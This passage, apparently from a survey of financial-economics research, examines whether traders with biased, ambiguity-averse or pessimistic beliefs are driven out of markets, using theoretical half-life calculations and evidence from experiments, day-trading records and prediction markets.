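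Ambiguity aversion, a preference for known over unknown probabilities, is another source of caution. Daniel Ellsberg documented it in 1961, and economists have used it to explain why many people own no shares or invest mostly in their own country. These explanations hold only if ambiguity-averse traders stay in the market and affect its prices.

In *Living with ambiguity*, Condie (2008) studied whether ambiguity-averse traders are driven out of complete markets when their rivals maximize expected utility and know the true odds. The ambiguity-averse traders have a set of possible probabilities in mind and choose the portfolio that does best under the worst of them.

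Suppose a trader with logarithmic utility thinks the chance of heads is between 55% and 65%, when it is actually 60%, and she judges each bet by its worst case. If a claim that pays $1 on heads costs $0.60, she won't bet on heads because the chance of heads could be as low as 55%, and she won't bet on tails because it could be as high as 65%. She refuses to bet at any price between $0.55 and $0.65.

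If total output is the same after heads and tails, the informed trader sets the price at 0.60. The ambiguity-averse trader holds a riskless portfolio and keeps her share. But she does not trade at these prices, so she has no effect on them.

If total output varies, someone must bear the risk, and they earn a premium for it. With output 22% higher after heads, the price of the heads security settles at about 0.55 when the informed trader holds most of the wealth. The ambiguity-averse trader still refuses to bet, and her wealth relative to the informed trader's halves about every 144 periods. If her range of probabilities for heads is narrower, from 58% to 62%, she buys some of the heads security, but she acts as if she were certain of 58%. Because that belief is slightly wrong, her relative wealth still halves about every 840 periods.

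As Beker summarizes in *Asset Prices, Market Selection and Belief Heterogeneity*, ambiguity-averse traders who consider a range of odds survive only if the true odds lie strictly inside that range and they are fully insured. Blume and Easley conclude that this kind of ambiguity aversion can explain unusual prices only in the short run, or in a market where no expected-utility maximizer knows the true odds.

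### A milder form of ambiguity aversion

Guerdjikova and Sciubba (2012), in *Survival with Ambiguity*, raised two objections to this result. First, Condie's ambiguity-averse traders don't know the odds and the traders they compete with do, so they may vanish because they are less informed rather than because they are averse to ambiguity. Second, planning for the worst case is an extreme attitude, and a milder one might have different effects.

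In their model, everyone has the same information. Suppose that each period nature picks one of two coins at random. One lands heads 80% of the time and the other 40%, so heads has a 60% chance overall. Traders can bet on heads or tails but not on which coin nature picked. An ordinary trader cares only about the 60%. An ambiguity-averse trader works out her expected future utility with each coin, *V*₁ and *V*₂, and values the uncertain future at

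*φ*⁻¹(½*φ*(*V*₁) + ½*φ*(*V*₂))

where *φ* is an increasing function that bends downward, so differences between the coins make her worse off.

This makes her act as if the worse coin were more likely than it is, so her bets are less accurate. She may also save more or less than an ordinary trader with the same discount factor. If her future is worth 3 units of utility after heads and 1 after tails, it is worth 2.6 units on average with the better coin and 1.8 with the worse one. The table compares three forms of *φ*, with numbers chosen to give each trader the same distorted belief, a 56.4% chance of heads.

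| *φ*(*y*) | Ambiguity aversion as utility rises | Loss from less accurate bets | Effect on saving | Net effect per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log *y* | falls | −0.3% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| −exp(−0.46*y*) | stays constant | −0.3% | 0 | −0.3% |
| 8.8*y* − *y*² | rises | −0.3% | −1.6% | −1.9% |

The last column is the difference between the ambiguity-averse trader's survival index and that of an ordinary trader with the same information. If ambiguity aversion falls as people become wealthier, a trader who is close to ruin is especially averse to ambiguity. She therefore saves a lot, which can more than make up for her worse bets.

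In the working paper, traders of the first kind survive with positive probability, while traders of the other two kinds vanish with positive probability in otherwise identical pairs. The published version, Guerdijkova and Sciubba's *Survival with ambiguity* (2014), has a stronger result. If total output varies and the ambiguity is large and never goes away, some ambiguity-averse traders drive out ordinary traders with correct beliefs and set prices in the long run.

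The condition is that a trader's ambiguity aversion, *A* = −*φ*″/*φ*′, falls as utility rises and that her "prudence" toward ambiguity, *P* = −*φ*‴/*φ*″, is more than twice *A*. A rough calculation explains the factor of two. When the coins differ only a little and *v* is the variance of her expected utility across them, extra saving adds about ½*vA*(*P* − *A*) to her survival index, and worse bets subtract at most ½*vA*². The gain is sure to exceed the loss if *P* > 2*A*. A logarithmic *φ* lies exactly on the boundary, and a square-root *φ* satisfies the condition.

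Ambiguity-averse traders can affect prices in the long run only if the ambiguity lasts. If every toss uses the same unknown coin, everybody learns which coin it is, and ambiguity-averse traders survive but end up behaving like everyone else. They also survive without affecting long-run prices if total output is constant, because they can insure themselves completely. The two models agree on this but disagree about risky economies, where ambiguity-averse traders vanish or lose their influence in Condie's model and some of them take over in Guerdijkova and Sciubba's. Which result applies depends on how traders' ambiguity aversion changes as they become poorer.

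### Caution about disasters

A trader who prepares for rare disasters usually falls behind bolder traders between disasters. Suppose shares gain 5% in a normal year and lose 40% in a disaster, while cash earns nothing. A bold trader holds only shares, and a cautious one keeps half her money in cash. Her wealth relative to his falls by 2.4% in each normal year and rises by a third in a disaster, so one disaster makes up for about 12 normal years. She gains on him in the long run only if disasters come more often than about once in 13 years.

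*Three Essays in Macroeconomics and Finance* (Li, 2022) builds a detailed model of this kind and fits it to US data, including the Great Depression, the crisis of 2008–09 and the 2020 pandemic. One trader updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule. The other, a "robust" trader, suspects that her model of the economy is wrong and deliberately leans toward pessimism. In dangerous times, the true arrival rate of disasters is 0.12, but she uses 0.15, and raises it to 0.20 after a disaster strikes. A century of data would give her little reason to abandon her view. Nobody can buy insurance against disasters, so the traders act on their disagreement by holding different amounts of stock.

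The robust trader's relative wealth declines gradually in normal times and rises sharply in disasters. Li therefore warns against reading much into short-run changes in relative wealth. After a few decades without a disaster, the robust trader would appear to be losing out under almost any true disaster rate.

Li also proves that if traders have logarithmic utility, selection still favors accurate beliefs in the long run, whether or not traders can insure against disasters. With that utility, expectations don't affect how much traders save, so pessimists cannot gain by saving more. The robust trader's recoveries are large, but they don't fully make up for her losses if her rival knows the true rate.

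Investors can also stay fearful after a danger has passed. In the third essay, Li and Xiaowen Lei report that Chinese generations who lived through economic disasters such as the Great Leap Forward invest a smaller share of their wealth in risky assets, even when a similar disaster is unlikely to happen again in their lifetimes. As a result, their wealth grows more slowly than that of other generations.

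Lending produces a similar pattern in *The Dynamics of Leverage and the Belief Distribution of Wealth* (Datta and Sethi, 2023), where traders can hold cash or lend to risky borrowers. Wealth shifts toward optimists when borrowers repay in full and toward pessimists when many default. Total borrowing rises after good times, exposing more of the optimists' money to the next wave of defaults.

### Pessimists who save more

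When people can't insure because markets are missing, caution can raise a trader's share of wealth by leading her to save more. In *Wealth Dynamics in a Bond Economy with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, Tsyrennikov, Sargent and Cogley (2012) compared a trader who knows how incomes behave with one who has to learn it. In complete markets, the learner loses wealth and is eventually driven out. If the only asset is a riskless bond, the learner accumulates wealth and the better-informed trader ends up at her debt limit, but both survive.

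The reason is precautionary saving, the extra saving people do when they can't insure against a fall in income. Suppose two traders with logarithmic utility each earn one unit now and will each earn either 1.5 or 0.5 next period. They weigh both periods equally. The informed trader knows that the lower income has a 10% chance, but the pessimist thinks it has a 50% chance. If they can only borrow and lend, and the interest rate is zero, the pessimist wants to save about 0.11 units and the informed trader wants to borrow about the same amount. The pessimist therefore starts the next period richer than the informed trader, whichever income they earn.

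If there were an Arrow security for each outcome, the informed trader would sell the pessimist overpriced insurance against the bad one. They would divide next period's total income in proportion to the probability each had assigned to the outcome that occurred. The informed trader would get 64% of it in the good outcome and 17% in the bad one, so she would get the larger share nine times out of ten.

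Borovička's pessimists, who could trade a complete set of assets, usually had to short the risky asset on a large scale to survive. The pessimist who can trade only a bond can survive without short selling. She gains wealth by consuming less now and lending to a better-informed trader who has good reasons to borrow. Her extra wealth is not evidence that she forecast well.

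## How long elimination takes

Nearly all the theorems describe what happens as time goes to infinity, so they do not show how long a mistaken trader takes to lose her wealth. But the gap between two traders' survival indices is the average rate at which one falls behind the other. If the traders disagree only about how fast the whole economy grows, that rate can be so low that, over a lifetime, luck affects their relative wealth more than accuracy does.

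### Half-lives

If two traders have logarithmic utility and their survival indices differ by 0.01, the logarithm of the ratio of their wealth changes by an average of 0.01 a period. The ratio halves when its logarithm falls by log 2, or 0.693, so its half-life is 0.693 divided by the difference in their indices, or about 69 periods. If both traders instead have relative risk aversion *γ*, the ratio of their consumption takes *γ* times as long to halve.

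The table applies this to the coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Each trader competes with an equally patient rival who knows the odds, and everyone has logarithmic utility.

| Belief in heads | Index gap | Half-life in flips | One flip a year | One flip each trading day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.0811 | 9 | 9 years | under two weeks |
| 50% | 0.0201 | 34 | 34 years | seven weeks |
| 55% | 0.0051 | 136 | 136 years | about six months |
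| 59% | 0.0002 | 3,300 | 3,300 years | 13 years |

The gap is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so an error one fifth as large lasts about 25 times as long.

A half-life describes the ratio of two traders' wealth, not either trader's share. If the trader who believes the chance of heads is 50% starts with 99.9% of the wealth, it takes about ten half-lives, or 340 flips, for her rival to catch up. After 200 flips she typically still has about 95% of the wealth, and the price of the heads security has risen only from 0.500 to 0.505.

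Differences in patience have half-lives too. A trader with a discount factor of 0.95 takes 66 periods to lose half her wealth relative to one with a factor of 0.96. If they have the same beliefs and logarithmic utility, her relative wealth falls steadily, by about 1% a period, whereas a less accurate trader's relative wealth falls only on average.

### Why luck hides a small gap

The average effect of a mistake grows in proportion to time, while the typical effect of luck grows only with its square root. For the trader who believes 50%, each flip changes the log wealth ratio by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. After 100 flips, the average change and its standard deviation are both about 2. After 10,000 flips, the average change is about 200, but the standard deviation is only 20.

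For small errors, the variance of each period's change in the log wealth ratio is about twice the index gap, so the less accurate trader's chance of being ahead after a given number of half-lives does not depend on the size of the error. If two traders start equally rich, that chance is about 28% after one half-life and falls to 5% after about eight.

A QuantEcon lecture simulates a mild optimist and an accurate trader with ordinary utility. Growth has a standard deviation of 2% per unit of time, and the optimist overestimates its average by 0.2 percentage points, expecting, for example, 2.2% when the truth is 2%. The lecture doesn't specify the unit of time, but a year would suit a standard deviation of 2%.

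The simulation tracks each trader's Pareto share, the weight a planner would have to put on her utility to reproduce the market's outcome. With logarithmic utility, this is her share of consumption. For any other *γ* common to the traders, the one with the smaller Pareto share consumes less. The table gives QuantEcon's probabilities, along with typical shares calculated from the same model.

| Time | Probability that the optimist has the smaller Pareto share | Her typical Pareto share | Her typical share of consumption if *γ* is five |
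|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.76 | 27% | 45% |
| 500 | 0.87 | 8% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.7% | 27% |
| 2,000 | 0.99 | 0.005% | 12% |

If the unit of time is a year, the half-life is 139 years with logarithmic utility and almost 700 years with a *γ* of five. After a 40-year career, the accurate trader has only a 62% chance of being ahead.

Random variation in growth also makes it hard for the optimist to notice her mistake. With a standard deviation of 2% a year, a century of data gives an estimate of average growth with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, which is as large as her error. Wealth moves between the two traders according to the same ratio that a statistician would use to decide which of them is right, so selection in this market can't reveal a mistake much faster than a careful analysis of the data would.

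### One mistake or many

In *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, Yan describes selection in his calibrations as "excessively slow", even among investors with identical preferences.

His index, which includes half the square of an investor's error relative to volatility, suggests why. Suppose an investor overestimates the stock market's return by two percentage points a year, when returns have a standard deviation of 18%. The error is 0.11 standard deviations, which adds only 0.006 to the investor's index. With logarithmic utility, the investor's wealth takes about 112 years to fall by half relative to an accurate investor's.

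Accurate traders may also limit their bets against mispriced assets. Dumas, Kurshev and Uppal studied investors who face "sentiment risk", the risk that other people's mood will change unexpectedly. An investor who sees that a price is wrong must also predict how quickly it will correct, and hedge in case she is wrong about the timing. In their model, she hedges partly by holding long-term bonds alongside her shares. They conclude that rational investors can do little to exploit excessive volatility, and thereby eliminate it, "except in the very long run".

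These results concern mistakes about the market as a whole. In *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy*, Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden (2013) studied investors who misjudge the expected returns of many assets, and found that seemingly small mistakes cause severe losses. In their calibration, an investor whose expected returns are off by 20% loses almost 95% of his wealth and consumption in about 25 years. If his wealth fell by a constant percentage each year, it would halve about every six years. They estimate the welfare cost at about 40% of the economy's total wealth.

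Elimination is much faster with many assets because the losses from independent mistakes add up. Suppose an asset returns an average of 6% a year with a standard deviation of 18%, and an investor with logarithmic utility misjudges that average by a fifth, or 1.2 percentage points. His wealth relative to an accurate investor's halves about every 310 years if there is one such asset, but about every six years if there are 50 with independent returns and he misjudges each by the same amount.

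To lose money that quickly, however, he has to bet on all 50 mistakes. In this illustration, his holding of each asset is too large or too small by 37% of his wealth, so these errors total more than 18 times his wealth. With a relative risk aversion of five, they would total 3.7 times his wealth, and the half-life would lengthen to 31 years. The mistakes also have to be separate. An investor who is too optimistic about 50 technology companies, whose shares rise and fall together, has made something closer to one mistake.

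### Traders who learn

A trader who learns the odds doesn't have a constant half-life, because her mistakes shrink. Suppose she estimates a coin's chance of heads from the flips she has seen. After *t* flips, the average squared error of her estimate is *p*(1 − *p*)/*t*, where *p* is the true chance. Her relative entropy is roughly the squared error divided by 2*p*(1 − *p*), so on average it is about 1/(2*t*). On the hundredth flip she loses about 0.5% to a trader who knows the odds, and on the ten-thousandth she loses about 0.005%. Adding up these losses gives roughly ½ log *t* after *t* flips, which is why the gap between learners grows only logarithmically.

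Her relative wealth therefore halves each time the number of flips she has seen quadruples. Starting from flip 100, it halves by flip 400 and again by flip 1,600. The tenth halving comes at about flip 105 million, which takes over 400,000 years at one flip each trading day. For a trader who always believes the probability is 55%, relative wealth halves ten times in about 1,400 flips.

Inaccurate traders also last longer when accurate traders learn slowly. Easley and colleagues estimated how long a Bayesian who has settled on slightly wrong odds can expect to hold more than half the wealth against one rival. That time depends on the size of her error and on how fast the rival's regret grows. In the table, *ε* is her error in the chance of heads, the traders start equally rich, and the last two columns apply the same reasoning to the 60% coin.

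| Rival | How the lead lengthens as *ε* shrinks | Fixed belief of 55% | Fixed belief of 59% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian with four equally likely odds on her list, one correct | like 1/*ε*² | up to 270 flips | up to 6,700 flips |
| Learner who estimates the odds from scratch | at most like 1/*ε*³ | about 460 flips | about 21,000 flips |
| Learner whose regret is √*t* | like 1/*ε*⁴ | about 38,000 flips | about 23 million flips |

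The bottom row may overstate the delay in practice. Computer scientists usually prove how large an algorithm's regret can be in the worst case, but Easley and colleagues point out that the delay depends on its actual regret, which may be lower.

Selection can also stop if traders learn to agree. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Nonergodicity, and Wealth Inequality* (2026), a comment on an earlier paper of the same name, examines a calibrated model in which traders live for 50 years on average and update their beliefs from a common signal. They start with beliefs spread evenly between zero and one. After a year, the difference between any two traders' beliefs has shrunk to about a third of its initial size. The standard deviation of beliefs is 0.2 among traders in their first year and 0.0004 among those aged five to twenty.

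Once traders agree, they make the same bets and their relative wealth stays constant, so essentially all the differences in wealth arise in the first few years of life. A trader who was lucky in those years stays richer than her contemporaries.

According to Easley and colleagues, learning and selection should create momentum in prices while elimination is under way, so that past gains tend to be followed by further ones. When an asset pays off, learners raise their estimates of its chances of paying off again, and wealth moves toward the traders who had bet on it most. Both effects push up its price.

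### What makes selection fast

The index gap has to be about 0.07 a year for a mistaken investor to lose half his relative wealth within ten years. With logarithmic utility and a single bet on a stock market with a standard deviation of 18%, he would have to misjudge the average return by about 6.7 percentage points a year. That is a large error, though people do make such errors in a boom.

Smaller errors produce the same gap if a trader repeats them often enough. A trader who puts a probability at 55% when it is really 60% reaches that gap with 14 independent bets a year, and one who puts it at 59% needs about 330. So selection could act quickly on someone who misprices hundreds of short-term contracts a year, such as a bookmaker or an options dealer.

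Trading more often does not speed up selection if every trade relies on the same long-run forecast. For the investor who overestimates the market's return by two points a year, the error over one day is 1/252 of the annual error, but the standard deviation of daily returns is about 1/16 of the annual standard deviation. His expected loss per day is therefore 1/252 of his expected loss per year, and his half-life is 112 years whether he adjusts his portfolio daily or annually. Selection would be faster if he misjudged more independent assets, as in the example with 50.

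Leverage matters because the loss from a mistaken position grows with the square of its size. With logarithmic utility, QuantEcon's mild optimist borrows five times what she owns when she has little of the wealth, and so invests six times what she owns in the risky asset. If lenders let her borrow only as much as she owned, her excess position would be a fifth as large, and her half-life would rise from 139 years to about 3,500.

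Borrowing limits can protect mistaken traders by limiting the size of their bets. But leverage also exposes accurate traders to forced sales, as in Shleifer and Vishny's model, so a quick exit is weaker evidence that a trader was wrong if the trader was heavily indebted. Traders can also leave much sooner than any half-life implies, because they may quit after a few losses. Researchers can use trading records to measure how often this happens.

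## What experiments and trading records show

In the survival theorems, nobody enters or leaves the market, and a mistaken trader usually loses her influence on prices as she loses her share of wealth. In real markets, losing money, leaving the market and losing influence on prices need not happen together. A trader may lose money for years without quitting, or quit while she is ahead. She may be replaced by a newcomer who forecasts just as badly. She may also bet too little to ever affect prices. Researchers do not agree on which outcome the hypothesis is about. Gladyrev, Powell and Shestakova (2014), in *The Effect of Financial Selection in Experimental Asset Markets*, state it as the claim that traders who lose money leave the market. There is strong evidence that most active small traders lose money, but only weak evidence that they disappear as a group.

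### Laboratory tests

Kendall and Oprea (2018) ran the most direct test in *Are biased beliefs fit to survive?* Their subjects divided wealth between consumption and two securities whose values depended on the Monty Hall problem. In the usual version of this puzzle, a prize lies behind one of three doors. A contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens an empty door from the other two. Switching to the remaining door wins two times out of three, but most people think the odds are even.

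Kendall and Oprea wanted to know whether biased traders might survive by investing more than accurate ones. The earlier formulas can be applied to a trader with logarithmic utility who gives an event a 50% chance when the true chance is two thirds. The relative entropy of her beliefs is 0.057, so if she and an accurate rival consume the same share of their wealth, the ratio of her wealth to the rival's halves about every 12 rounds. If the rival consumes 10% of her wealth each round, the mistaken trader can keep up only by consuming less than 4.8% of her own.

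In the main treatment, most subjects formed severely biased beliefs and consumed too much, while the minority with accurate beliefs consumed close to the best amount. The biased majority lost wealth relative to the minority because they both bet badly and saved too little. Kendall and Oprea take this as strong support for the market selection hypothesis.

The theory doesn't require these two mistakes to go together. Perhaps people who can solve the puzzle are also better at planning their consumption. If so, the link might not hold for other errors, such as a careful saver being too optimistic about an industry she likes.

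In an earlier experiment with the same puzzle, *Are Judgment Errors Reflected in Market Prices and Allocations?* (2004) found that when every subject in a group made the error, market prices reflected it. Competition between just two subjects who avoided the error removed it from prices, without the mistaken subjects first losing their wealth. A likely reason is that a lone informed trader can buy a claim worth $0.67 for just over the $0.50 that everyone else would pay, whereas two informed traders bid against each other until the price is close to $0.67.

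People may also bet less when they suspect they are wrong. In *Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea ran betting markets, auctions and committees using 15 classic tasks that lead people into error. Letting people choose how strongly to take part greatly reduced some errors in the group's results and had no effect on others. Much of the difference depended on whether people who did well at a task were also more confident about it. When they were, the group's accuracy improved before any money changed hands, but errors remained when people were confidently wrong.

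### Day traders in Taiwan

The most complete trading records come from Taiwan. *The cross-section of speculator skill* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2014) uses records of every trade on the country's stock exchange from 1992 to 2006. It covers day traders, who buy and sell the same stock on the same day, because such trades are almost certainly bets on the price.

About 450,000 people day traded in an average year. Of the 277,000 who traded more than about $20,000 worth of stock, roughly 55,000 (20%) beat the market after costs. Much of their success was luck. When Barber and colleagues ranked traders by one year's returns and followed them through the next, only the top 4,000 or so, less than 1% of all day traders, reliably made money again.

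The top 500 went on to earn 0.38% a day after costs, while traders who lost money in the first year went on to lose 0.29% a day. At that rate of loss, a trader who put all her wealth into day trades every day would lose half of it in about 240 trading days. Without trading costs, it would take about 600 days.

Trading costs complicate the test because commissions and taxes shrink a trader's wealth even if her forecasts are accurate. In *Learning Fast or Slow*, Barber, Lee and colleagues (2018) calculate that day traders lost an average of 0.24% a day after costs and 0.07% before them. About 70% of their losses therefore went to brokers and the government instead of to better traders.

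Most day traders soon quit. Of those who had day traded on at least ten days, 44% were still active after one year, 24% after two and 15% after three. Unprofitable traders were only slightly more likely to quit than profitable ones. For each month, Barber and colleagues calculated the share of each group that stopped day trading for at least a year. The last two columns of the table show how many traders would remain after 12 months if that share quit every month.

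| Days of experience | Profitable traders who stop | Unprofitable traders who stop | Profitable traders left after 12 months | Unprofitable traders left after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–49 | 5.4% | 6.6% | 51% | 44% |
| 50 or more | 3.6% | 4.7% | 64% | 56% |
| 400 or more | 1.6% | 2.1% | 83% | 78% |

Barber and colleagues stress that the gaps in the second and third columns are very small. They add up over a year, but far too slowly to remove unprofitable traders. In an average month, only 9% of traders with at least 400 days of experience had made money over their day-trading careers.

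Large losses did drive people out faster. Traders who lost almost 0.9% a day quit at a rate 72% higher than those who broke even. But results between a loss of 0.3% a day and a gain of 0.3% made little difference to how quickly traders quit.

Unprofitable traders with at least ten days of experience also kept trading, and they generated 72% of day-trading volume over the whole period and about 80% in its last few years. Part of that increase comes from the method, because the researchers had to classify everyone as a novice at first. Day trading stayed at around a fifth of the exchange's total volume from 1995 to 2006 even though three quarters of day traders quit within two years, so newcomers evidently replaced those who left.

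Trading volume does not measure influence on prices. The best day traders earned more in stocks that are hard to value and around earnings announcements, which suggests that they had better information or reacted to it sooner. But their returns do not show how far they moved prices toward the right values, or how far unprofitable traders moved prices away from them.

### Why a losing group can last indefinitely

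Barber and colleagues use a simple example to show how steady entry can keep unskilled traders in the market even though each one soon quits. Suppose 21 people take up trading every year. One of them has skill, earns $1 a year and stays for ten years. The other 20 lose $1 each and quit after a year. From the tenth year on, the market always contains ten skilled traders and 20 unskilled ones, so two thirds of the traders are unskilled.

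The example can also be used to test whether newcomers are sensible to try day trading to find out if they have talent. The group loses $10 a year, so each newcomer can expect to lose about 48 cents over her career. People with realistic expectations would try day trading for money only if day traders as a group made a profit. Day traders in Taiwan lost money as a group after costs in all 15 years, so newcomers there must have been too optimistic or have enjoyed trading enough to pay for it.

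Outside income can keep a losing trader in the market. Suppose a trader loses 20% of her account every year and adds $2,000 from her wages. The account shrinks when it holds more than $10,000, because her losses exceed her deposits, and grows when it holds less. It eventually settles at $10,000, and she can keep losing $2,000 a year as long as she keeps making the deposits.

Her share of the market's wealth can stay constant too. If better traders spend their profits instead of reinvesting them, their accounts do not grow at her expense. If other people's accounts grow by 3% a year, she can keep her share by increasing her deposits at the same rate.

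In a complete market, she could bet her future wages too, and would eventually lose them. A real broker won't accept 40 years of future wages as collateral, so she has new money to bet every year.

### Who quits in other markets

*Day Trading for a Living?* (Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti, 2019) followed everyone who began day trading Brazilian stock-index futures between 2013 and 2015. LeCompte's *Day Trading a Bust?* gives their number as 19,646, and BloombergQuint's *Day Traders in Brazil Study Would've Done Better With 9-to-5 Job* reports that 1,551 of them, or 8%, kept going for 300 sessions. Of those 1,551, 97% lost money, and only 1.1% earned more than the Brazilian minimum wage.

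Even the best result might have been luck. In an earlier version of the paper, Chague and colleagues reported that the top trader earned $310 a day with a standard deviation of $2,560. Over 300 days, that average is about two standard errors above zero. If none of the 1,551 traders had any skill and trading cost nothing, about 28 of them would still have averages at least that many standard errors above zero.

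Finance Magnates reports that about 30% of people who traded for a single day made a profit, compared with 3% of those who continued past 300 days. This difference could arise even if practice made no one worse. For example, a trader whose average daily loss stays at 11% of the standard deviation of her daily results has a 46% chance of being ahead after one day but only a 3% chance after 300. Her expected total loss grows faster than the standard deviation of her total result.

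The Brazilian figures show people losing money and quitting. They cover one group of beginners, so they do not show whether later beginners replaced those who quit.

A British study found that winners also quit early. In *Are the least successful traders those most likely to exit the market?*, Ma, Fraser-Mackenzie and colleagues (2021) analyzed 2.3 million trades by 5,164 clients of a spread-trading firm between 2006 and 2012. The clients bet on whether the FTSE 100 and DAX 30 stock indices would rise or fall, choosing a stake per point. A client who staked £50 a point on a rise won £1,000 if the index rose 20 points. Half the trades lasted about ten minutes or less.

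Ma and colleagues measured success by the Sharpe ratio, which they calculated as a trader's average profit per trade divided by the standard deviation of her profits. Traders who roughly broke even were the least likely to quit, and the chance of quitting rose for those with much worse or much better ratios. Traders who held on to losing positions also tended to quit sooner. Ma and colleagues suggest that successful traders may stop to protect their gains.

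Part of the V could come from how they measured success. A ratio based on a few trades depends heavily on luck, so people who quit early will tend to have very high or very low ratios, even if their results did not influence their decision to quit. For traders with no skill, the ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.20 after 25 trades but only 0.02 after 2,500. Still, the Taiwanese records contain a similar pattern after allowing for experience. Day traders who gained more than 0.3% a day were more likely to quit than those who roughly broke even.

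The records come from a single firm, so a client who stopped trading there might have moved to another. Managers at three firms told the researchers that clients rarely switch. Two larger sets of accounts from Britain and South Africa gave similar results where the researchers could compare them.

In the British data, losses drove out some bad traders, but the people who remained or arrived were not more disciplined as a result. New clients became less disciplined over the period, and the proportion of noise traders rose during the financial crisis of 2008–09.

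Whether traders quit may depend on their contact with other traders as well as on their results. In *Does social communication make investors stay in the market?*, Tong and Preda (2024) studied 4,731 retail currency traders over 18 months. Those who took part in an online forum were 16–30% less likely to quit than those who did not. The forum may have encouraged people to stay, or committed traders may have been more likely to join it.

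### Profits on prediction markets

Prediction markets come closer to the setting of the theorems. A typical contract is an Arrow security that pays $1 if a named event happens. The largest such market, Polymarket, keeps a public record of every account (called a wallet).

Most wallets lose money, and a small share of them take most of the gains. In *Beyond Profit Rankings*, Jia and Sun (2026) examined 1.54 million wallets with trading results from January to mid-October 2026 and found that 69% had lost money and the top 1% had taken 89% of all gains. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) studied 588 million trades worth $67 billion and found that the top 1% of winning users took 76.5% of profits.

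Concentrated profits are only weak evidence of skill. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that they are normal in betting and that 1.3% of daily fantasy sports players took 91% of the profits in 2015. If a few people bet most of the money, they will collect most of the winnings even if everyone is equally skilled. A large profit may also depend on only a few events. According to *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026), only three of the 100 Polymarket wallets that traded the most money were also among the 100 that traded in the most events.

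The number of losing wallets is also a poor measure of how much wealth has moved, because a wallet that lost one dollar counts as much as one that lost thousands. A Bloomberg analysis found that more than 100,000 wallets had lost at least $1,000 since the start of 2025 (reported in Chepkova, 2026, *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows*). One person can also own several wallets, so when a wallet stops trading, its owner may not have quit.

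Some traders seem to have lasting skill, but how many depends on the kind of skill. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) separated bets on whether an event would happen from bets on when. Among 13,241 accounts that had bet on timing often enough to test, 7.8% had profits that luck alone would produce only 5% of the time, and an estimated 1.4–3.8% had real skill. Of the accounts that passed the test in the first half of the data, 22.5% passed again in the second half, compared with 9.0% of other accounts. Almost no accounts had real skill at predicting whether events would happen.

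Tests of this kind can easily classify lucky traders as skilled when several bets depend on one event. A trader who backs the same party in ten states may win all ten bets because of a single national swing. In Jia and Sun's simulations, when the test treated related bets as independent, 12.5–39.4% of the traders it identified as skilled were merely lucky. A test that accounted for the links between bets reduced that share to 0.4–0.6%.

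Traders can also profit by getting better prices, without forecasting more accurately than others. Akey and colleagues found that successful traders tend to post an offer and wait, while unsuccessful ones accept whatever price is available. Suppose two people both know that an event has a 60% chance. If one is in a hurry and pays the other $0.61 for a contract worth $1 if the event happens, she loses a cent on average to someone whose forecast is no more accurate than hers.

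### Who sets the price

If losing traders have little effect on prices, a market can be accurate before it has driven anyone out. Crane and Strumpf (2026) studied this in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, using account records from Kalshi, an American exchange that opened its election markets a month before the 2024 presidential election. Buyers spent $338 million in those markets.

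People who made a single trade behaved most like partisans. They put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris and had the lowest returns of any group. Traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to how their neighborhoods voted. Those with over 5,000 trades each had the highest returns.

The casual traders had little influence because they bet small amounts. A month was too short for most of them to have lost their influence through repeated losses. The most active traders may have grown rich by forecasting well in other markets, but they may equally have earned their money in some other way.

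Limits on stakes seem to give casual traders more influence. PredictIt, an exchange that limited each trader to $850 per contract, was less accurate in 2024 than four markets without such a limit. In 2016, positions on PredictIt also followed party loyalty fairly closely. Registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Donald Trump, compared with 36% for registered Democrats.

The evidence on accuracy is limited. Crane and Strumpf use the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. In the national race, the four markets without a limit scored between 0.166 and 0.185, PredictIt scored 0.219, and three models based on polls scored between 0.241 and 0.252. Since Trump won, these scores imply that the forecasts gave him a chance of roughly 57–59%, 53% and 50–51%, respectively. One election cannot show which of these forecasts was best. Kalshi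 also did better in the battleground states, but results in those states tend to move together. In 24 small contests for the House of Representatives, a model based on polls did better than Kalshi.

Research also attributes Polymarket's accuracy to a minority of traders. Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung studied 1.72 million accounts from 2023 to 2025. The Jerusalem Post reports that they found about 3% of traders were responsible for most of the movement of prices toward the correct outcome. LeCompte reports in *Wisdom of a Few?* that 44% of these traders still counted as skilled when the researchers tested them on new data.

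*Whether Is Not When* found that the trades of accounts with timing skill added nothing to what prices already revealed about whether an event would happen within days. This seems to conflict with the earlier result, but both can be true if skilled traders' information enters the price as they trade. Someone who sees the price would then learn nothing more from seeing who traded.

### What a better test would require

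A proper test would have to measure accuracy separately from profit, because finding that traders who made money grew richer doesn't show whether they forecast accurately. Researchers could score each person's forecasts on one set of events, then see whether the accurate forecasters gained wealth on later ones.

It takes a lot of data to show that accurate traders pull ahead. Suppose one trader knows that an event has a 60% chance and an equally rich rival believes 55%. If both have logarithmic utility, the accurate trader needs about 1,100 independent bets like this to have a 95% chance of being ahead. A thousand bets on the same election would count for much less because their outcomes are related.

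For the same reason, a short live trading contest between AI models could reveal little about their skill. Suppose one model's average yearly profit equals the standard deviation of its yearly results, which would be very good. Its rival's results vary just as much but average zero. If the two models' results are independent, the better model has only a 58% chance of winning a one-month contest and a 76% chance of winning a one-year contest. The contest would have to run for more than five years for that chance to reach 95%. Placing more trades within the month would help only if they were separate bets.

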